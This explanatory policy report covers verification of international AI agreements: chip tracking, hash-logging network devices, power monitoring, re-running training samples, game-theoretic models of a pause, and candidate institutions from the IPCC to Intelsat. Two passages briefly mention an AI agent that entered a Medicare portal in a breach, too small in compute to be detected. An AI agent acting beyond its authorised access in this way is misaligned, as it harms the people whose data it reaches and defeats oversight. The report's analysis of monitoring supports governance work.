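*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it is labour-intensive and does not provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level includes short-notice visits, taking sample chips apart and checking for active deception, and the scale's creators don't think anyone can yet do all of this.

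Export checks are also politically easier than treaty inspections. A foreign customer accepts them to get American chips, whereas under a treaty the United States would have to admit Chinese inspectors too. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze such legal and political obstacles, but acknowledge that these may stop an agreement before any technical limit does.

### Devices on chips and networks

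Counting chips does not show what they are used for, but chips could keep their own records. A feature called secure boot is meant to let a chip run only approved system software, which could then sign a record of the code and data behind each model. According to Baker and colleagues, developers have already published a limited version of such records. A record from which the chip's owner could not omit anything was still only a design in 2025.

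Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to one another. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit, to run confidential safety tests. The pilot is good evidence that a cooperative company can let outsiders test a model privately, but weaker evidence that the method would work under a treaty, because a government might try to defeat the chip's security.

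Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand such an attempt. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security features. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Each country would also have to trust chips the other had designed or made.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing data centres and design them mainly for security. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose one that records everything entering and leaving a data centre. For each piece of data, the device gives inspectors only a hash, a short digital fingerprint from which nobody can practically reconstruct the original. The operator keeps the data and, if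 inspectors later ask about a particular hash, has to produce data that matches it.

Inspectors need to check only a sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and they choose *k* records at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records the data centre produces.

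Cankaya and colleagues have specified this device but have not built one. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the data centre, not to detect the work as it happens. Devices that read all the traffic between individual chips would show more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the equipment around the chips.

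Inspectors could also measure power use and compare it with what the declared work should need. At the speed used above, a data centre running 10,000 chips for 100 days does about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the estimate could be wrong by 10%, up to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP might go unnoticed, which is more than three times the draft agreement's limit, so the method is more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed two problems to solve for this method, which were finding suitable sensors and predicting how much power a given job should use.

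### Re-running samples of declared work

A developer normally saves copies of a model as it trains. Inspectors could choose one of these copies at random, repeat the next stretch of training on their own computers, and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy. Repeating 1% of a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take 2,900 chip-days, or 29 chips for 100 days.

Inspectors could repeat part of a training run to check that the declared training took place. The results may differ slightly even when the operator's records are accurate, so inspectors would have to allow some error. They would also need further tests to catch invented records. Baker and colleagues describe this method as a proposal drawing on earlier research, and some of those tests did not exist in 2025. Governments would also have to build computers that both sides trust. Repeating part of a run cannot show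 that the operator did nothing else, so inspectors would have to combine it with power measurements or network records.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Methods that rely on people need little new technology. Inspectors could interview staff, companies could guarantee employees regular private contact with inspectors, and an agreement could offer rewards for reporting violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, with precedents in other fields. Nobody knows how well they would work for AI, especially where employees might fear the state.

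Methods that rely on insiders to report a violation work better when more people know about it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94% (1 − 0.99²⁸⁷), compared with 10% for ten people. These methods are therefore better at exposing a large secret project than a small research group, and they will become weaker if AI takes over more of the staff's work.

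Intelligence agencies can already look for violations without the other country's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its sources, so other countries may have to take its word.

Combining several methods can make up for the weakness of each. Three independent methods that each miss half of all violations would together miss one in eight. The benefit is smaller if the same trick defeats all three, but a large effort to deceive the technical devices would involve people who might reveal it.

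### The transparency trade-off

Inspections can also harm the country that admits inspectors. According to Gan, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that a rival can exploit what it learns, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

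Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each country, and reliable checking takes five inspections. If each inspection reveals secrets worth 3 to the leader, the leader loses 15 in total, so it refuses to sign. The follower has fewer secrets to lose. If it loses only 1 per inspection, its total loss is 5, and it would sign the same agreement.

The harm an AI inspection could do depends on what the inspectors see. A list of data centres could help a rival choose targets for sabotage, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk. Training code and model weights are more sensitive because a rival could use them directly. An inspector who copied a new training method would give away part of the lead that the agreement was supposed to protect.

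Privacy-preserving methods are meant to let inspectors check compliance without seeing the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues describe one arrangement in which inspectors supply and guard the computers that run their tests, while the developer guards the room that holds the computers and controls what leaves it. The developer's model goes in, and only a pass or fail result comes out. A hundred such results contain at most 100 bits of information, far too little to reconstruct a model with billions of weights.

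The developer still has to be sure that nothing else leaves the room, and the inspectors have to be sure that the tests are genuine. A processor is hard to trust because either side might have tampered with it during design or manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues propose a network device in which no single processor has to be trusted by both sides. A simple optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that they receive only the expected hashes.

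A halt to training is the strictest kind of agreement, but it may be the easiest to verify without access to secrets. Inspectors can confirm that chips are switched off without reading any code, but if companies may keep training under safety conditions, inspectors have to learn something about the training. Governments are less willing to accept a halt, however.

### How long monitoring could hold a pause together

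Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how much monitoring a pause would need. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind have both stopped improving their AI. Each can keep to the agreement or secretly start again, with these payoffs before the cost of monitoring:

| What happens | Payoff to each country, or to the one described |
|---|---|
| **It advances secretly and the other never responds** | 3.2 |
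| **Both pause** | 2.5 |
| **Both race** | 1.0 |
| **It keeps pausing while the other advances** | 0.6 |

If monitors discover the cheating in time, the other country starts racing too and both get 1.0. Let *q* be the chance of that. Cheating is worth 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*), which is less than 2.5 if *q* is above 32%. Two independent methods that each had a 20% chance of detecting the cheating in time would be enough (1 − 0.8² = 36%), so monitors do not have to be nearly certain of catching a cheat.

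"In time" means before the follower draws level. That takes 12 months at the start of the pause, not six, because the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and has less to learn as the gap closes. If monitors make *m* discoveries a month on average, their chance of success within a window of *w* months is:

*q = 1 − e^(−mw)*

A 32% chance requires *mw* to be about 0.383, so with a 12-month window *m* must be at least 0.032. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and each gains 1.5 from pausing rather than racing, so neither will accept an *m* above 0.056. The agreement therefore works only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

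The window shrinks even if both countries comply. They keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up after one year of the pause and 5.7 after two. The agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it means the countries never agree.

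The pause also ends sooner if the leader responds slowly. If the leader needs two months to restart, the pause lasts 11 months instead of 19. It lasts about 25 months if the agreement requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and includes checks that the work is done, because the pause then makes both countries safer and is worth more to them.

A follower with more chips leaves less time to respond. In Gan's main case, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed when the two have equally capable models. The most extreme case with a six-month lag gives the follower the leader's full research capacity but no help from its ideas. In the model, research capacity doubles every 12 months, so the time to catch up is:

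*12 × log₂(2 − 2^(−6/12)) = 4.4 months*

The follower needs less than six months because it has the leader's current compute, which is more than the leader had when it made the same progress. Deterrence then takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main case (12.0 / 4.4). Both times apply at the start of the pause. The comparison changes the source of the follower's progress as well as its compute. A follower that had the leader's compute and also learned from its ideas would catch up even sooner.

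That much monitoring would cost more than either country would pay, so they would not agree unless it became cheaper. If the follower learns nothing from the leader, the lead needed for an agreement to work at the start is at least 11.6 months when the two have equal compute, 7.3 months when the follower has half the leader's compute, and 4.9 months when it has a quarter.

China is about half a year behind the United States and has a much smaller share of the world's AI compute, so the last of these conditions would be met at first. This gives some support to Amodei's wish to keep chip controls during negotiations. It also shows a drawback of giving China American chips in return for compliance, since each delivery would shorten the time the United States has to respond to cheating.

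Gan made up the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the model is better for comparing agreements than for predicting how long one would last. The model has no false alarms, although in practice a false alarm could restart the race. Its monitoring cost covers resources but not lost secrets, so it leaves out Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. It also assumes that catching up with the paused leader is decisive, but in the main case, a leader that waited for the pause to end would still be the first to reach AI better than the top human experts.

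A government might cheat even when cheating is a bad bet, and a 32% chance of discovery would leave it a 68% chance of success. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would require an *m* of 0.19 at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country would accept.

The danger of racing makes a pause attractive, but it can also make the pause harder to enforce, because the leader may be unwilling to carry out its threat to resume racing. Using the scenario's estimate that an immediate race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, Gan finds that the leader would rather keep waiting than resume racing in response to cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement works only from then until about month ten.

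### Falling compute needs, small sites and use after training

Critics object that any limit on compute will go out of date as training requires fewer chips. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 2,900 chips to train today will take about 36 in four years. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the search for undeclared sites would be the first part of verification to fail, because a small data centre looks like many other buildings. Even now, they cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger ones would be hard to hide.

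They reply that the other methods weaken more slowly. Inspectors can watch each known chip no matter how little compute a dangerous model needs, although the cost rises as more owners come under the rules. If every new chip went straight from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for undeclared chips only once, when the agreement began. That is a reasonable answer for future chips, but it does not address the roughly one million existing chips whose owners may already be unknown.

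Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot hold back a particular capability forever. They would use it to oversee the newest and most capable models, so that people can understand a new danger and prepare for it before it spreads. Verification would then lengthen the adaptation buffer that Toner describes.

Developers can also spread training across several smaller sites, which makes satellite images and building inspections less useful. Tracking chips from the factory would still work in principle. Reports from staff would too, because splitting a project up doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people who know about it.

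The last objection is that a limit on training does not cover the use of finished models, which can do harm or help build better models without another large training run. Baker and colleagues reply that using a model on a very large scale also takes thousands of chips for months, so most of their methods could check that too. Scher and colleagues would first have inspectors determine whether chips are training new models or running existing ones.

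Small-scale use is much harder to check. The power it draws could be smaller than the error in a power measurement, and only a few people need to know about it. Records kept by the chips or the network might eventually cover it, but those methods are the furthest from being ready. A single agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal uses too little compute for the other technical methods to detect, so governments would still depend on developers to report what it did.

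## Which institutions could do the work

Inspections and incident reports achieve little unless some organisation collects the results, judges them and can act on a violation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs that international bodies might do, from supporting safety research to controlling chips, and groups them into four possible institutions. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, sorts earlier proposals into seven models. Most of these ideas can be reduced to five jobs: assessing the science, setting standards and certifying who meets them, inspecting, developing AI jointly, and sharing the benefits. Governments could give these jobs to separate bodies, new or existing.

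### Scientific assessment

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does no research of its own. Governments nominate scientists, who review published studies. For a recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. Government delegates then approve the key documents line by line, and may change the wording only if it stays consistent with the scientists' full report. The IPCC cannot make anyone cut emissions. Its influence comes largely from the delegates' approval, because a government that has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dispute it later.

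This procedure would be harder to use for AI. Climate science was an established field, but Ho and colleagues find relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI, and experts disagree about them, so governments could more easily push the conclusions their way. The IPCC is also slow, with six or seven years between its main assessments. At the slower of the UN panel's two rates, the size of the software tasks that AI agents can handle would double every seven months, or 12 times in seven years. The UN panel was much quicker than the IPCC, reporting five months after the General Assembly approved its members.

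### Standards and certification

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, sets minimum safety standards for flying. It audits governments rather than airlines, checking whether a country's aviation authority has proper rules and enforces them, and it publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but the American regulator can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country falls short of ICAO's standards. China and the European Union have similar policies.

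Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, want to copy this system for AI outside the military. Their International AI Organization would work in four steps:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards.
2. Each state puts them into its own law and licenses its own developers. It might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
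3. The organisation certifies the states that have such rules and enforce them.
4. Certified states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and refuse to sell those states chips.

The organisation could also refuse to certify a state until it had written the fourth step into law. International punishments often fail because each government hopes another will bear the cost. Under this rule, the trade restrictions would apply by default, and a government would have to change its law to avoid them. But if one important market left, others might follow.

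Certifying countries has an advantage over regulating products, because a country's rules can also cover models that companies use only internally, such as the agent in the Medicare breach. Developers would deal with their own national regulator, so they would reveal fewer secrets to foreigners. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

Trade restrictions would be harder to enforce for AI than for aviation. Authorities can stop an uncertified aircraft from landing, but customs officers cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped design a medicine. The threat of losing export markets would also influence some countries more than others. Suppose complying with the standards costs a country 10 units, and selling AI to all foreign markets is worth 40. Exclusion would cost more than compliance only if certified states made up over a quarter of those markets.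 Even then, the United States could retaliate, and many countries depend on its models. The scheme would therefore constrain followers more than the leader, unless the leader joined willingly.

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. The finding supports tying certification to trade, though states may have accepted trade penalties mainly in treaties they already meant to keep.

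### Inspection

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare a government's records of its nuclear material with what they find at its sites. If they find a violation, the agency can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The nuclear powers have supported the system because they all want to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons.

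The United States and China have a less clear common interest in AI inspections than in nuclear ones, because each would be the other's main suspect. Each could also veto Security Council action against itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI treaty with the same rules would require inspections in countries such as Brazil and Japan but leave the United States and China largely unchecked.

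The IAEA's rule for board seats would suit an AI institution. Each outgoing board reserves seats on the next one for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, along with seats for countries that are not at the frontier. A country that caught up would gain a reserved seat, so members would not have to renegotiate the institution each time a lead disappeared.

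The IAEA's history also shows the risk of giving inspectors limited powers. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The agency's board did not approve a model agreement with wider inspection rights until 1997. An AI inspectorate would have less time to correct such a mistake, so it would need from the start the right to look for undeclared chips.

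### Joint development

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share machines that few could afford alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, each has one vote on the council, and scientists publish their results. Countries have a strong reason to stay because their physicists want to use the machines.

Ho and colleagues suggest a similar AI Safety Project, which would give researchers computing power and access to advanced models. Companies might refuse that access, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them. CERN is a worse model for building frontier AI, because sharing results as openly as CERN does would spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones.

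Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, is a closer comparison because satellites were both profitable and strategically important. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes how it worked. In 1962 an American law created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the network with other countries. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own it. Members invested in the system and paid to use it. They received satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technology. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade, which gave members a strong reason to stay.

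MacAskill and Hadshar think a similar project could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. The United States would gain allied talent, resources and legitimacy, and its allies would gain access to the technology and a say in its use. They leave open whether anyone should build AGI this way.

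American allies have more to bargain with now than they did when Intelsat was founded in 1964, because the AI industry needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. This should get them better terms but could slow the talks. A joint AGI project would be harder to set up in other ways too. The American government controlled the rockets that launched satellites, whereas private companies own most AI chips and the leading models. AGI would also have more military value than satellites did, so Washington would be less willing to share it. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, for a joint project to stop the technology from spreading. One partial answer is to give a few founding members full access and later members less.

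The Soviet Union was not a founding member of Intelsat, and it set up a much smaller rival in 1971. Leaving China out of an AI project would be riskier because China is much closer to the frontier in AI than the Soviet Union was in satellite communications. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that including China could reduce racing and the danger of war, but they consider a small group of allies much more feasible.

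### Whether a joint project would concentrate power

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill wants a joint project to have a monopoly, but with several governments as owners so that none controls it. Critics can object that this would put the world's most powerful AI under one organisation, with no competitor to check it. MacAskill replies that the leading country might slide into dictatorship if it built AGI alone.

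The voting rules determine whether shared ownership would prevent control by one country. Intelsat based votes on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1% at first and never less than 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5% from other members, so the United States could block these decisions but not make them alone. For some of them, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so with their support the United States could then pass those decisions even if Europe objected.

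MacAskill's plan would give the United States 52% of the votes. If decisions needed only a simple majority, it could win every vote alone. If a decision needed two thirds, it would need about 15 of the other members' 48 percentage points. The list of decisions that need a larger majority would therefore protect the other members more than their ownership shares would. That list should at least cover military use, the training of stronger models and changes to the voting rules.

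A government could still ignore the vote if all the data centres were on its territory. MacAskill would spread control of the chips and weights among members, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have spread nuclear plants. That would protect members from one another, but not the rest of the world from the group. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest sharing benefits with non-members so that members do not become overwhelmingly dominant, but this would not give non-members a vote.

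Intelsat's first rules were also temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited the United States to 40% of the votes and took management away from COMSAT. The United States had promised to renegotiate in exchange for a quick deal and early control, at a time when everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. If using AI to speed up AI research made the US lead in AI grow instead, Washington would have less reason to keep such a promise.

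### Sharing the benefits

Gavi, a partnership of governments, companies and charities, negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poorer countries and helps pay for new vaccines. Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative that would similarly buy or develop AI for people whom commercial developers serve badly. The Collaborative could use access to its models to influence governments, for example by offering them only to countries that accept safety rules.

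Many countries lack the electricity, training and local businesses they would need to benefit from a model. A general model that is useful for medicine may also help someone make a weapon. The Collaborative could reduce this danger by offering models as an online service, which it could withdraw, rather than handing over the weights.

### Set-up times and a six-month lead

Most of these bodies took years to set up. The exception in the table is a network of national AI testing institutes.

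| Body | First proposal or commitment | Formal start | Months between | Main work began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Institutes' network** | May 2024 | November 2024 | 6 | Joint tests, late 2024 |
| **IPCC** | May 1987 | November 1988 | 18 | First report, 1990 |
| **ICAO** | November 1944 | April 1947 | 29 | Compulsory safety audits, 1999 |
| **Intelsat** | May 1961 | August 1964 | 39 | First satellite, 1965 |
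| **IAEA** | December 1953 | July 1957 | 43 | First inspections, early 1960s |
| **CERN** | December 1949 | September 1954 | 57 | First accelerator, 1957 |

If an institution takes *S* months to set up and the lead is *L* months, governments have to begin *S − L* months before the leader reaches a dangerous capability. Otherwise the follower will reach it before the institution opens. If the lead were six months and the institution took as long to set up as Intelsat did, governments would have to begin 33 months ahead. An institution that came too late for one capability could still deal with the next, but governments cannot wait until they know exactly which capability to regulate.

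Provisional arrangements can save time. Intelsat launched its first satellite under its interim agreements, eight years before the permanent ones took effect. ICAO's founders set up a provisional organisation that began in June 1945, seven months after their conference opened. The founders of both organisations put off some of the hardest questions.

Scientific assessment, shared testing methods and an incident register could start early because they need little more than staff and information. Certification would take longer because states have to pass laws. Inspections need the consent of the countries that have the most to hide. A joint project would also need money, data centres and the cooperation of private companies.

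### The network of national institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) records that governments agreed in Seoul on 21 May 2024 to cooperate on AI safety science. That November they launched a network of their AI safety institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

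The members have run three joint exercises. In the first, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that they recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, to see how differences in method changed the results. The second exercise examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member except the United States among the participants. The third covered AI agents and problems such as fraud and leaks of sensitive information, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). These exercises helped the institutes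 compare methods but gave the network no authority over any developer.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* predicted that a small group of allied institutes could agree on standards quickly. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, 20 months after its launch. That is fast for an international body but more than three times as long as a six-month lead. The guidance covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and getting the best performance out of a model.

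The institutes also depend on others for access to models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted an American review before Britain's institute tested new OpenAI and Anthropic models. The administration lifted its block on early access on 11 October. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the British institute is again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but under voluntary agreements. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

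Smaller partnerships can supplement the network. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says that Britain and Canada agreed in October to share information on frontier risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The same day, about 400 researchers from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would also keep a register of serious incidents, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The institutes could draft those standards and start the register before governments agreed on a treaty, but companies would report only what they chose to unless national laws required more.

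### Three ways to start

Governments could start with an agreement between the United States and China, a club of willing states, or a body open to every country.

| | States it includes | How soon it could act | What would keep members in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two states first** | The two with most frontier developers | Months for an incident channel, longer for limits | Fear that the other would retaliate or race |
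| **A club** | Willing states, probably without China | Weeks for a declaration, perhaps years for binding rules | Access to markets, chips or models |
| **A body open to all** | Potentially every state | A year or more | Reputation and aid, unless large markets enforce its rules |

Starting with an agreement between the United States and China works best for incident warnings and limits on the most capable models, because no other country's commitment can substitute for either of theirs. This approach also depends most on a single relationship, and even the incident channel the two countries have agreed to has been slow to start.

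The Paris Call for AI Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, could become a club. Developers who sign it promise to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI took part. The announcement gave no timetable or penalties, but Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the principles to get access to markets. By then, 18 heads of state and government had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If enough large markets adopted Macron's condition, the Call could come to resemble Trager and colleagues' certification scheme.

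Offering access to chips or models could attract more members, but mainly if the United States joined, and the US government opposes new AI regulators. Countries can also run Chinese open-weight models without joining, so access to American frontier models would only give them capabilities about half a year more advanced.

A club can decide faster, but Ho and colleagues warn that it may have a harder time enlisting other countries later. Trager and colleagues say starting small might help, because more states may agree if they expect a club to go ahead without them. Either could be right, depending on whether outsiders need what the club offers. Intelsat attracted many countries that wanted satellite service, but the Soviet Union could build its own system, as China can with AI.

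UN Secretary-General António Guterres prefers a body open to all. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight". The General Assembly will discuss responsible AI informally on 15 December, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the plan.

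An open body suits scientific assessment and benefit-sharing, because both gain from wide membership and need little enforcement. ICAO is evidence that such a body can also set effective safety standards if a few large markets act on its findings. The institutes' network could write the first AI standards and later hand them to an open organisation. China might reject rules that American allies had written without it, so the founders would do better to invite Chinese experts to help draft them and promise China a board seat from the start.
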